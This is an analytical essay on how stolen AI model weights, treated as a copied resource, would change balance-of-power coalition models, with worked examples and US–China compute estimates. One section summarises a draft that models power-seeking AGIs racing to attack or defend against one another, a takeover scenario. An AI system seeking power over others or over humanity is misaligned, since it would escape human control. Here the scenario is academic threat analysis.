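# Stolen AI model weights as a resource transfer in balance-of-power models

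## How formal models define power, coalitions and stability

Balance-of-power models are mathematical accounts of how states with no authority above them keep one another in check. Most of them treat power as a stock of some resource, which a state increases by taking it from another state through war or the threat of war. Whatever one side gains by taking, another loses. Standard balance-of-power models therefore have no way to represent the theft of an advanced AI model. A thief who copies a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) from a developer's servers gains something, perhaps a great deal, but the developer still has the model and can keep running it.

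The main prize in such a theft is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer can also lose algorithmic secrets, its unpublished methods for training or running models more effectively, which an employee can carry away in memory. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, copies part of the other model's ability without access to its weights. Compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models, is much more like territory, because a state can't copy a data centre and has to build, buy or seize one.

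### One resource, fixed in total

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) complained, in a passage that *Balance of Power and System Stability* quotes, that scholars could not agree whether "balance of power" meant a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description of international systems, the goals of decision makers or a recipe for peace. Formal modelers use the term more narrowly, to ask whether purely self-interested states, with nobody to enforce their promises, will end up preserving one another's existence.

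The basic model comes from the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook's 1986 article *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*. Each of n states holds some amount of a single power resource, with rᵢ denoting state i's holding. The list r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) is the current division of that resource, and R is the total. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook 1990) describes the resource as infinitely divisible, as the thing states try to maximise, and as the measure of their ability to overcome adversaries. A state that gains some of the resource can therefore gain more of it more easily.

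*Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 2010), the online edition of a chapter from the 1989 book, gives only one explicit rule for its game, which is that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. It also assumes that total resources, R, are constant and that the winner absorbs the loser's resources. A state with 70 units that conquers a state with 30 therefore ends up with 100. In every transfer, one side gains exactly what the other loses.

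States in the model also put survival ahead of enrichment. No state will help another to more than half of R, however generous its own share of the spoils, because a state with more than half can defeat everybody else combined and will then do so. This makes R/2 the number on which everything turns, and the vocabulary of the model follows from it:

- A winning coalition is a group of states whose resources add up to more than R/2.
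- A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that stops winning if any one member leaves.
- An essential state belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. A state that belongs to none is inessential.
- A predominant state holds more than R/2 alone, and a near-predominant state holds exactly R/2.

The theory at this stage omits war costs, geography and economic growth. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose add all three, along with preventive war, in their 1989 book. Growth in that version lets total resources rise, but a growing state draws on its own economy, not on another state's stock.

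### Threats and answers to threats

In the model, coalitions propose new divisions of the resource, and the states that would lose under a proposal look for a way to respond. This process does not require any fighting.

The following definitions are slightly simplified. A threat is a proposal by a winning coalition C to replace the current division r with another, r′, in which the members of C gain at the expense of some outsider, the target. A counterthreat is a rival proposal r″ from a different winning coalition that includes the target. It must be at least as good as r′ for any member of C whose help the target needs, or that member would stay with C. A counterthreat is viable if the original attackers have no further proposal that undoes it.

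The target therefore offers resources to lure a defector out of the attacking coalition, while the attackers offer resources to keep that member. The attackers have an advantage because they can promise the target's own resources as well as anything else they capture. The target survives, when it does, because the attackers cannot promise any one member more than R/2 without risking their own elimination. If the target can match an offer of R/2, the attackers have nothing better to offer.

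### Which states survive

The model has two notions of stability. Ordeshook and colleagues call a system stable when no state faces the possibility of losing its sovereignty. Resource stability also requires that the existing division of wealth and power not change, except where some economies do better than others.

Theorem 1 of the 1986 article concerns survival: a system is stable exactly when every state in it is essential.

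An inessential state is doomed because it belongs to no minimal winning coalition. Any winning coalition that includes it would still win without it, and the remaining members could then divide its resources as well. For example, if four states have 100, 100, 90 and 10 units, half the total is 150. Any two of the larger three have at least 190, while the smallest state can bring any one of them to 110 at most. It never turns a losing side into a winning one, so no other state has a reason to keep it alive. It also cannot buy protection, because handing over everything it owns would lift the largest state only to 110, still short of half.

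An essential state is better placed because it belongs to some minimal winning coalition, which could not win without it. Any attacking coalition must share at least one member with that coalition, because two groups that each hold more than half of the total resources must overlap. If the shared members join the target's side, the remaining attackers hold less than half and cannot carry out the threat. The ceiling at R/2 then keeps the attackers from outbidding the target for those members.

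The theorem also covers the case where one state is predominant. That state forms a minimal winning coalition by itself, so every other state is inessential and can expect to disappear.

A state's size alone does not determine whether it is essential. If three states each hold less than half of the total resources, any two outweigh the third, so all three are essential however unequal their shares. With five states of 60 units each, any three form a minimal winning coalition, so all five are also essential and therefore safe. Yet none of them could secure itself by transferring resources to just one other state, because even all 60 of its units would leave the recipient 30 short of half. It would have to recruit two partners. Essential states all have something to bargain with, but the strength of their positions varies a good deal.

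### When the division stops moving

Theorem 2 concerns the resources themselves: the division is stable only if one state holds exactly half of the total.

Suppose a state holds exactly R/2. The others together also hold R/2, so they can stop it but cannot beat it. The state would like to grow, but any gain would make it predominant, so no partner will help it. It will not join a war that brings it nothing, and without it no coalition can get above half, so the distribution of resources stays as it is.

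A state with more than half of the resources takes everything. If every state has less than half, some winning coalition can always propose a division that its members prefer, and the state it targets has to respond. In a stable system the target survives, but it may have to give up some resources to do so, which changes the division. Resources keep moving until the largest state holds half.

In the model, states are safest when one of their neighbours is near-predominant. Each of them can form a two-member minimal winning coalition with that neighbour, so each is essential, even if it has almost no resources left. Any division of resources that meets the condition of Theorem 2 therefore also meets the condition of Theorem 1, but the reverse does not hold.

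The condition holds only at an exact value, though. In a world of 300 units, a state with 149 still has an incentive to join in pressing the others for one more unit, a state with 150 stays where it is, and a state with 151 takes over the whole system. Governments cannot measure one another's strength that precisely, and an AI system's contribution to that strength is especially hard to measure. The theorem is more useful for explaining which way states are pushed than for predicting that any actual system will settle at that point.

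### Five countries and 300 units

Niou and Ordeshook's example has five countries, A, B, C, D and E, with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units respectively. The total is 300, so a winning coalition needs more than 150.

| Minimal winning coalition | Combined resources | Most that remains if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 170 | 120 |
| A and C | 170 | 120 |
| A and D | 160 | 120 |
| A and E | 160 | 120 |
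| B, C, D and E | 180 | 140 |

The table is complete. Any winning coalition that includes A contains one of the four pairs, and the four small countries can win without A only if they all join, because the strongest three have a combined strength of only 140. Every country appears somewhere in the table, so all five are essential and, by Theorem 1, the system is stable. D and E each have a third of A's strength but are just as secure as A in the theorem's sense.

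Suppose A and B now threaten the other three. They have 170 units against 130, and they could divide the spoils so that each finishes with 150. Neither would agree to let the other have more. Country E, facing elimination, responds by immediately ceding 30 of its 40 units to A. The division becomes 150, 50, 50, 40 and 10.

A has now received, without fighting, everything it could have gained from the war. B cannot win A back, since the only better offer would make A predominant and B its next victim. The four smaller countries together hold 150, enough to block A. E survives with 10 units and is still essential, because A and E together have 160.

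E's transfer also saves C and D, which gave up nothing. If C had made the transfer instead, it would have kept 20 units, and D and E would have benefited. The arithmetic shows that some state can give up enough to secure peace, but it doesn't determine which state will. In a real crisis, states might argue mostly about that.

The largest country, A, can also be the target, but the same distribution of resources that protects the smaller countries also protects A. The other four together outweigh it by 180 to 120, but A needs only one of them to change sides. With D, it has 160 against 140, and D has reason to consider a good offer because it would otherwise be tied for smallest partner in a coalition of four.

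All of this depends on the transfer conserving total resources. When E cedes 30 units to A, E loses what A gains, and R/2 stays at 150. The countries know exactly where this dangerous threshold is, so they can stop short of it.

### Taking the promises out

The 1986 model belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what coalitions could achieve without following each player's moves. This obscures the question of why an attacker should trust its allies to divide the spoils as agreed.

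Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, instead models the problem as a noncooperative game in extensive form: a tree of moves in which states act in turn, see what the others have done, and cannot make binding commitments. Some of his results contradict older thinking. Constant-sum systems with two to five actors can be stable, and conflict of interest promotes their stability. In one well-defined sense, the most stable system has three actors, which many earlier writers had denied. Niou and Ordeshook's definitions lend support to this result, since in a three-state system a state can be inessential only if another is outright predominant.

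Wagner also found that each type of system has at least one distribution of power that leads to peace as well as survival. Among these peaceful distributions, the more stable ones are unequal. This is consistent with Theorem 2, where the resting point has one state as strong as all the others combined, but it fits less well with the common idea of a balance as rough equality among the great powers.

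Surprisingly, a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability. Two states that attack a third must worry about which of them will absorb more of it, because an ally that pulls ahead becomes the next threat. Wagner thinks an important reason victims stay independent is that allies cannot stop one another from exploiting the division of a victim, and he offers the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast attackers absorb resources and how fast states can redirect their own. If the allies could sign an unbreakable contract, they would no longer have this quarrel, and the victim would lose the protection it provides. For the same reason, Wagner thinks William Riker's 1962 coalition theory goes wrong in assuming that partners can enforce their agreements, not in treating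 politics as zero-sum.

Wagner's rules do not allow voluntary transfers such as E's 30 units. Niou and the political scientist Robert Powell had each objected that a victim would do better to hand over just enough to bring one attacker to R/2. Wagner replies in a footnote that, even if the rules allowed transfers, this would work only if the other attacker had no chance to respond before the transfer was complete. Otherwise, the other attacker can make the victim a counter-offer, and the two will prefer to join against the state that tried to collect. In the example, B would see A about to take 30 units from E and would offer E an alliance instead. That seems right, and it means that the rescue in the 1986 article works only where a transfer is quick or hard to interrupt.

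Niou and Ordeshook's 1990 paper reformulated their theory using noncooperative game theory. Their main conclusion is that a balance of power ensures the sovereignty of every state in at least one world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of elementary physics. This existence result shows that anarchy does not have to end in conquest, but it doesn't estimate how often it does.

In a later reply, *The Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2001) makes a stronger claim for the mechanism. Horowitz finds that if every threatened country must be able to serve as a crucial partner in deterring any threat, members of minimal winning coalitions are guaranteed not to lose any resources. Under the weaker, more traditional assumption that some coalition must be available to deter any threat, the guarantee extends to countries outside those coalitions. On that view, E keeps its 40 units, and even the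 10-unit state in the earlier example loses nothing.

The two camps differ over what states foresee. If B expects that helping to strip E of resources today will leave B exposed tomorrow, it has a reason to defend E's resources as well as E's existence. If B considers only the current round, it lacks that reason and E loses resources. Horowitz does not assume that the formal guarantee holds for real states, and lists conditions that may break it, including uncertainty combined with a taste for risk, aversion to conflict, technology that favours attack, economic growth, and alliances too rigid to shift. This is worrying for a world with advanced AI, because people already expect the technology to bring about several of these conditions.

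### "The Polarity Problem" and advanced AI

All of these models are about states. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, tries to model power among advanced AI systems. It considers whether the future will belong to a single superintelligent system (a unipolar outcome) or to several (a multipolar one). The actors are artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which it defines as strategic and power-seeking.

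Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention coalitions only in passing in their draft. They argue that multipolar outcomes are probably safer for humanity. If one AGI in ten shares human values, a lone survivor has a one-in-ten chance of being friendly, while a large population will contain some friendly members. They add that even if most AGIs are hostile, humans may keep some influence as part of a strategic coalition, as smaller states do. They do not model how such a coalition would form, who would need whom, or what would hold it together. In Niou and Ordeshook's terms, they hope that humanity will be essential, but they do not test whether it would be.

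The formal part is about timing. Lag time is the interval between the start of the first AGI's rise and the start of the second's. Attack time and defence time are how long an AGI needs, once it is able to act, to prepare and carry out an attack or a defence. In the simplest version the leader attacks as soon as it can, the follower defends as soon as it can, and the outcome is unipolar whenever

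attack time < lag time + defence time.

The follower has to make up its lag as well as prepare its defence, which gives the attacker an advantage in the model. With average values of 60 for the lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, and a small spread around each, a unipolar outcome is close to certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, its probability falls to about 0.003.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure power in time, converting computing power, material resources and intelligence into it through their effect on the three durations. Actors cannot transfer resources in this model, so one follower cannot lend its strength to another. When the draft turns to many AGIs, each one decides separately whether to attack all the others, defend itself or get on with something else. Having more AGIs still helps the defenders, because an attacker must divide its effort and beat every opponent in time,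 and because an AGI that is unsure of its place in the queue has more reason to defend. But five such agents never combine their resources, as B, C, D and E do to reach a total of 180.

The draft also assumes that the AGIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that a lagging AGI has no reason to make concessions to the leader, because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards and the concessions would only strengthen its incentive to do so. This conflicts with Niou and Ordeshook's example, in which the threatened country, E, survives by making concessions to the leader.

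The draft and the 1986 model disagree less than they seem to, because the draft's argument concerns two agents. With two states of unequal strength, the 1986 model implies the same result: the stronger state is predominant, and tribute does not protect the weaker one. E's concession works because B, C and D remain, and the four states together hold exactly as much as A. If B, C and D were absent or unable to combine, the resources E gave A would help A conquer E. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that large gains from trade might give a leader reason to keep a bargain, which would favour a multipolar outcome, but they leave that case for later work.

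None of the draft's parameters represents theft. A stolen model would most naturally be represented as a shorter lag, since the follower no longer has to develop what it has copied. Suppose the attack time is 30 and the defence time is 3. With a lag of 60, the leader wins because the attack time is less than the lag plus the defence time, which is 63. If theft cuts the lag to 15, that sum falls to 18 and the follower gets its defence up in time. The theft protects the thief without delaying the victim, an effect that the balance-of-power models leave out. But the draft does not help answer the question those models were built for, who could then combine against whom, because no actor in it holds a stock of power that could be added to another's.

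## Taking a resource compared with copying it

Balance-of-power models, unlike the one in "The Polarity Problem", give each state a stock of power that another state can add to its own. But power in these models moves only by conserved transfer, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. When a thief copies a resource instead, it gains x units, the victim keeps everything it had, and the total R rises by x.

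| Transfer | Thief | Victim | Bystanders | Total | Half the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest or cession of x | gains x | loses x | unchanged | R | R/2 |
| Copying worth x | gains x | unchanged | unchanged | R + x | R/2 + x/2 |

Niou and Ordeshook's theory has no rule for copying. The results about copying below follow from their definitions, but Niou and Ordeshook did not prove them. The variable x is the power the thief gains, which may be much less than the power the model gives its developer.

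Fixed totals are also common outside international relations. One example is *pillage games*, which economists use to study wealth that the strong can take from the weak. *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010) defines an allocation as a list of the players' wealth that always sums to 1, so one player can gain wealth only if another loses it. This is true even though the definition of power is very loose. A coalition must not become weaker when it gains members or when its members get richer, and it must become stronger if all of them get richer.

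### Ideas and objects

Growth economics distinguishes between rival and nonrival inputs to production, which these models do not. Jones's *Paul Romer* (2019) reviews the work for which Romer, an economist, shared the 2018 Nobel prize, and divides inputs into objects and ideas. Objects, such as machines, land or an hour of a doctor's time, are rival, meaning that if one person is using them, another can't. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same formula at once without depleting it.

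Jones writes output as Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is all the rival inputs. A firm that wants to double its output of an antibiotic can build a second laboratory with the same equipment and equally good chemists. It has to pay for all of X again, but it doesn't have to reinvent the drug. Much like the second laboratory, a state that steals model weights needs its own chips and engineers but doesn't have to repeat the developer's research. Weights and algorithmic secrets therefore belong in A and follow the copying rule. Compute belongs in X, so seizing a data centre is an ordinary conserved transfer.

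American courts have had trouble with the difference between taking a resource and copying it. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that someone who infringes a copyright does not "wholly deprive its owner of its use". A federal appeals court later drew on that reasoning when it reversed the conviction of Aleynikov, a former Goldman Sachs programmer. He had uploaded the bank's source code to a server in Germany, but the bank still had the code.

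New York's highest court held that a person can intend to misappropriate code even if the owner can still use and control the original, according to Willkie's *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018), a law firm's note on the state prosecution. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) provision explicitly covers both taking and copying. One clause applies to anyone who steals or carries away a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, and another to anyone who copies, downloads or transmits it without authorization.

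### The assumptions that fail

Copying breaks the assumption that total resources, R, are constant. It also breaks the assumption that a winner absorbs the loser's resources. Copying alone can never eliminate the victim, which keeps all its resources.

In the models, power also moves from the weak to the strong. A state can overcome a weaker adversary, and a coalition can impose a new division only if it holds more than half of all resources. Theft often benefits weaker states instead, because the states that are behind have the most to copy. A thief doesn't need a coalition, or even much strength of its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models are attractive targets for actors ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states.

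In Wagner's game and in Niou and Ordeshook's example, everyone is assumed to see what has happened. That assumption also fails when weights are copied, because a thief has good reason to hide the theft and a victim whose files are all still in place may not notice it. States may then disagree about both who holds what and how much makes up half the total.

In the older models, a state can also give away a unit only once. If E cedes 30 units to A, it can't cede the same 30 to B, but it could give both of them a copy of the same AI model.

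The last assumption is that one resource can be both the goal of states and the measure of their strength, as it is in Niou and Ordeshook's model. This holds while the total, R, is fixed, because a state that gains units always gains a larger share. But copying increases the total, so the victim keeps all its units while its share shrinks, leaving it less able to overcome the others.

Much of the theory still holds. A coalition still needs more than half of the total to win, and no state wants to help another gain more than half. The two theorems, on survival and on a stable division, describe how resources are divided at a single moment, not how that division came about, so they apply after a theft once the new total is known.

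### Who pays for a theft

It helps to track each coalition's margin, meaning its combined resources minus R/2. A coalition wins if its margin is positive.

Conquest does not change R/2. A coalition's margin rises by x if it contains the thief but not the victim, and falls by x if it contains the victim but not the thief. Its margin stays the same if it contains both, because the gain and loss cancel, or if it contains neither.

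Copying raises the amount a coalition needs to win, R/2, by x/2. A coalition that includes the thief also gains x, so its margin rises by x/2. The margin of every other coalition falls by x/2. Neither change depends on whether the coalition includes the victim.

In the example with A, B, C, D and E at 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, suppose B acquires 20 units from A. If B takes them by conquest, the total stays at 300. If B copies them, the total rises to 320 and a coalition needs more than 160 to win.

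| Coalition | Margin before | After B conquers 20 from A | After B copies 20 from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (victim and thief) | +20 | +20 | +30 |
| A and C (victim, no thief) | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| A and D (victim, no thief) | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| B, C, D and E (thief, no victim) | +30 | +50 | +40 |
| C, D and E (bystanders only) | −20 | −20 | −30 |

For coalitions that contain only one of the two parties, copying moves the margin half as far as a conquest of the same size. Theft therefore harms the victim less than conquest would, but it harms the bystanders more. A coalition of C, D and E was 20 units short of winning before the theft and is 30 short after it, though none of them was involved.

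A and D are also no longer a winning coalition, because the 160 units they still hold between them are now exactly half the total.

The top row has no parallel in the older models, where a transfer between two allies doesn't change their combined strength. If B steals a copy of its ally A's weights, A may well be furious, but if the alliance survives, it will be stronger against C, D and E than before.

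### The price of a concession

In Niou and Ordeshook's example, E cedes 30 units, just enough to bring A to half of the total. In general, if the largest state holds r₁ of a total R, a conserved transfer has to supply R/2 − r₁ to bring it to half.

Now suppose that E hands over a copy of something instead. The total rises along with A's holding, so the copy must be worth an amount x for which

r₁ + x = (R + x)/2, which gives x = R − 2r₁.

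To reach half of the total, A must copy twice as many units as E would have to cede. With A at 120 and R at 300, A starts 60 units behind the other four combined. Ceding 30 units closes that gap because A gains 30 while the others lose 30. Copying leaves the others' resources unchanged, so A must copy 60 units, which brings it to 180 out of 360.

E might still prefer to give the leader a copy, since it would keep all 40 of its units. But E would struggle to find something worth copying, because a weaker state rarely has a capability that the leader lacks, and a leader gains nothing by copying an AI model worse than its own. In a balance-of-power model with only one resource, E would have nothing to offer.

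Real power has several components, so a small state might have one technique that A wants. The technique could even be worth more to A than to E, because in Jones's formula the same idea produces more when its user has more chips and engineers. A state with 40 units could then, in principle, give A something worth 60, though it would be unwise to count on this.

Even a state with something to offer would struggle to make the bargain last. Once A has reached 180 out of 360, E can give the same technique to B. If it is worth 30 units to B, the total rises to 390 and half of that is 195, so A is below half again and has a renewed interest in expanding. A would presumably foresee this and offer less for the technique. Land doesn't raise this problem, because once E has ceded a province to A, it can't also cede it to B.

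E can still cede territory, money or chips under the old rule, but other states' thefts increase the amount it must cede. After B copies 20 units from A, half the total is 160, and A needs 40 more units to reach it, which is everything E owns. E could no longer secure peace alone and survive, so it would have to persuade C or D to contribute.

### A resting point that no longer holds

If E cedes its 30 units and nobody steals anything, the division becomes 150, 50, 50, 40 and 10. A then holds exactly half, so by Niou and Ordeshook's second theorem the division stops changing.

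Theft by copying can end resource stability. Suppose that B copies 50 units' worth of capability from A and so reaches 100. The division is now 150, 100, 50, 40 and 10, for a total of 350. A still has its 150 units, but half the total is now 175 and nobody holds that much, so the division is no longer resource stable.

E is much worse off. It was essential only because of its coalition with A, and their 160 units now fall short of 175. With 10 units, E is essential only if some group of partners holds more than 165 units and no more than 175, so that adding E turns a losing coalition into a winning one. No combination of 150, 100, 50 and 40 falls in that range; the nearest totals are 150 and 190. E is therefore inessential, and by the first theorem the system is no longer stable. E gave up three-quarters of its resources for security, which it has now lost because of a theft between two other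 states.

A larger theft doesn't always put E in more danger. E is inessential when B ends up with more than 70 units but fewer than 130. If B reaches 130, A and D together have exactly half the total, 190 units, so they need E again. Governments are unlikely to plan around such precise thresholds, but the example shows that a small state's safety can depend on the size of a theft it may not know about.

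Resource stability is even more fragile, because one copied unit is enough to end it. If B copies one unit, the total becomes 301 and A's 150 is less than half. If A copies one unit from B, A has 151 out of 301 and is predominant, which by the first theorem leaves every other state inessential. In the original model, A needed a partner to take that last step and no partner would help, but A can copy without one. Stability survives copying only if A's gains equal those of all the other states combined.

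### Why copying differs from growth

Economic growth also raises R. If B's economy adds 20 units, the margins change exactly as they do when B copies 20 units, and bystanders lose the same amount. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose already included growth in their 1989 book, and Wagner analysed systems with a variable total as well as systems with a constant one. Copying may therefore not need a rule of its own.

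If state B copies an AI model from state A, B's gain depends on what A has built, whereas B's economy can grow whether or not A's does. B also avoids most of the cost of developing the model, which for a closed frontier model runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A has some control over B's gain, because it can protect its models better and build improved ones faster.

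This control has a drawback. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a race to build artificial superintelligence, points out that if espionage is possible, the United States' adversaries may keep pace with an American project. Each advance the leader makes also improves what a thief can copy, so a leader with poor security may speed up its rival's progress by trying to pull ahead.

This dependence also means that copying can bring the thief's models up to the level of the victim's, but not beyond it. If the thief's total power also ends up no greater than the victim's, the thief holds at most half of all power and so can't be predominant. Growth and conquest don't have this limit, and conquest also reduces the victim's resources as it adds to the conqueror's. But the limit applies only to what the thief gains by copying, so a thief with more chips than its victim could still end up stronger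 while using the same model.

### What the victim loses

An obvious objection to the copying rule is that victims of theft do lose something. A developer whose weights are copied still has its files, but it loses some of its standing relative to rivals, and it may also lose revenue and the benefits of secrecy.

The rule already includes the loss of relative standing. When B goes from 50 to 100 units by copying, A's share of the total falls from 50% to about 43%, although A still holds 150 units. A thief can thus close a leader's lead without reducing what the leader holds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this kind of loss when it notes that an actor may lose a substantial part of its lead even to operations less ambitious than stealing weights.

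When a thief copies x units of a resource, the victim's lead over the thief shrinks by x, and so does every bystander's. Under conquest, the victim also loses the x units, so its lead shrinks by 2x while a bystander's still shrinks by x. A bystander therefore has as much reason as the victim to object to a copy, at least on grounds of relative power.

How much any government should object to the copying of model weights depends on an old dispute about which gains matter to states. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, describes neoliberal institutionalists as assuming that states focus mainly on their own absolute gains, and structural realists as assuming that states are largely concerned with gains relative to others. A government focused on absolute gains could tolerate a theft that left its own capabilities intact. In the balance-of-power models this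 would be a mistake, because survival depends on relative power.

The pure copying rule leaves out lost revenue, which is an absolute loss to the victim. A more general rule has the thief gain x and the victim lose y. Pure copying is the case where y is zero, and conquest is the case where y equals x. In between, a coalition that includes the thief but not the victim gains (x + y)/2 in margin, and one that includes the victim but not the thief loses the same amount. A coalition of bystanders loses (x − y)/2, which shrinks as the victim's loss grows.

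If a thief sells cheap access to a stolen model and takes the developer's customers, y may become large, though probably only after some months. If an intelligence service runs the model for its own analysts, the developer loses no sales and y stays close to zero.

Secrecy is harder to classify. Romer's *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years* distinguishes nonrivalry, which concerns what production makes possible, from excludability, the power to keep others from using something, which depends on a society's choice of rules. A thief who copies model weights defeats the developer's power to exclude, but the developer can still use the weights. Losing a secret is therefore not in itself an absolute loss.

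Some capabilities, however, lose their value once a rival has them. Suppose a state's model has found undisclosed flaws in software that its adversary relies on. If the adversary steals the model, finds the same flaws and repairs them, the victim still has its model, but the attacks it had prepared no longer work. Here y could even exceed x, because the thief may destroy more of the victim's power than it gains. R would then fall, and the bystanders' margins would rise.

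## How much power a stolen copy gives

The copying rule leaves one number open: x, the power that the thief gains. The weights of a frontier model are the same file wherever they end up, but a state with a few thousand chips can do far less with that file than the company that trained it. A simple way to put a value on x is to split the power resource into two parts and multiply them:

power = A × K

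Here A is the quality of the best model a state can run (not the country A of the earlier example), and K is its compute. The formula is a simplified case of Jones's, with ideas in one factor and objects in the other. Niou and Ordeshook don't use a formula like it, so its implications are derived from an assumption, not taken from a published theorem.

Suppose the victim has quality A and compute K, while the thief has a worse model, a, and its own compute, k. The thief's power is a × k before the theft and A × k after it, so

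x = (A − a) × k

The thief's gain in this expression doesn't depend on the victim's compute. A thief gains nothing if it has no chips, however good the stolen model is, or if its own models are already as good. Just after the theft, both sides run the same model, so the thief's power is k/K of the victim's, the ratio of their compute.

If the victim has 72 units of compute and a model of quality 1, and the thief has 10 units and a model half as good, their powers are 72 and 5. The theft doubles the thief's power to 10, a gain of x = 5, which is about 7% of the power the victim gets from the same model. A state with one unit of compute and a model as poor as the thief's original one would gain half a unit of power from stealing the same model.

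The value of a stolen copy also depends on how much better it is than the best open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights). Anyone can download the open-weight model, so even a thief that has never trained a model gains only the difference between the two.

Including A also changes how much power a chip gives. After the theft, each extra chip gives the thief twice as much power as before, so the thief has more reason to smuggle chips and the victim has more reason to stop it. Seizing a data centre doesn't change the total number of chips, but it can change total power, because a conqueror with worse models gets less power from those chips than the previous owner did.

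### American and Chinese compute

The newest national estimates are in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips through customs records and domestic production figures. In October 2026 it estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. If China stole the best American model and ran it on all its AI compute, the product formula would put its AI power at about 14% of America's.

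Other estimates of the ratio are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also puts it at roughly seven, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine. Chip ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

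Smuggled and rented chips are the main reason to distrust all of these numbers. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A count by location misses chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The smuggled total is also uncertain, with Epoch AI's range through 2025 running from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the output of that many of Nvidia's H100 chips). If the 10% figure missed every smuggled and rented chip, and those were half of what Chinese developers use, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall only to about 3.6 to one. These assumptions are deliberately generous to China. Rented chips are also a risky way to run stolen weights, because the provider can cut off the service and may have to answer to American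 investigators.

The meaning of the ratio depends on who counts as the actor. Balance-of-power models treat states as the actors, so national totals fit them, but neither the American government nor any one company controls all 72%. *Why America Wins* defends a scenario for the next few years by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15–20%. The American project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, so if China stole its model, China's project would have at least half its power. China does steal both weights and secrets in the scenario, but still stays three to six months behind through 2028.

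Concentrating compute is hard in practice. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

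### Where a simple product is too crude

Multiplying by K assumes that a thousand copies of a model are a thousand times as powerful as one copy. This is about right for some work. Parrack argues that if both sides had equally good models, the United States could still deploy roughly nine times as much AI as China, enough to set several AI defenders against every AI attacker and outnumber China everywhere else. The assumption is less accurate for finding a single undisclosed flaw in a power grid's software, because a state needs to find it only once and may not need many chips to do so.

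Research falls between these cases. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster when their models are equally capable. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. AI Futures Project gets a similar curve from a more extreme case, in which AI systems multiply the pool of top researchers a thousandfold but progress speeds up only 25 times, because there aren't enough chips to test all their ideas. If this relationship holds, a state with a seventh of its rival's compute does research at a bit more than a third of its rival's speed. A stolen model therefore brings the thief closer to its victim in research than in deployment, but not level with it.

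States also have to divide K between research and use. A thief that has been using half its compute to develop models could stop, run the stolen model on all its chips, and immediately double its deployment. Its own models would then stop improving, which the formula doesn't account for.

Chips also differ in performance. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C at about 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5, so a thief with 910Cs needs more than three times as many chips as one with B200s or B300s to get the same output. The thief also needs skilled engineers to make a model built for one kind of chip run well on another. A stolen model doesn't include the data that would make it useful in a particular job, such as radar recordings or a factory's maintenance logs, so the thief has to supply that data.

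The formula could include a third factor that measures how well a country connects models to its armed forces and industry. This factor would not always favour the victim, because a country with many robots and automated factories may get more out of each copy of a model than its share of chips implies. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports a survey that rated China's AI in the physical world highly.

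Finally, states have power that doesn't come from AI. A more accurate formula would be M + A × K, where M covers armies, nuclear weapons and all other non-AI power. Theft changes only A × K. In the five-country example, B's theft of 20 units raised its power by 40%, but a copied model could do that only if AI already made up a large part of national strength. A state with nuclear weapons and hardly any chips is also much harder to eliminate than A × K alone would suggest.

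### Weights, secrets and distilled ability

So far the thief has taken a finished model. Algorithmic secrets and distillation affect A differently.

| What the thief gets | What happens to its A | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Jumps to the level of the stolen model and stays there | Chips to run the model |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rises faster, after a delay | Compute for experiments and training, and staff who can apply the methods |
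| Distilled ability | Rises part of the way towards models it can query | A model of its own to train, and further training |

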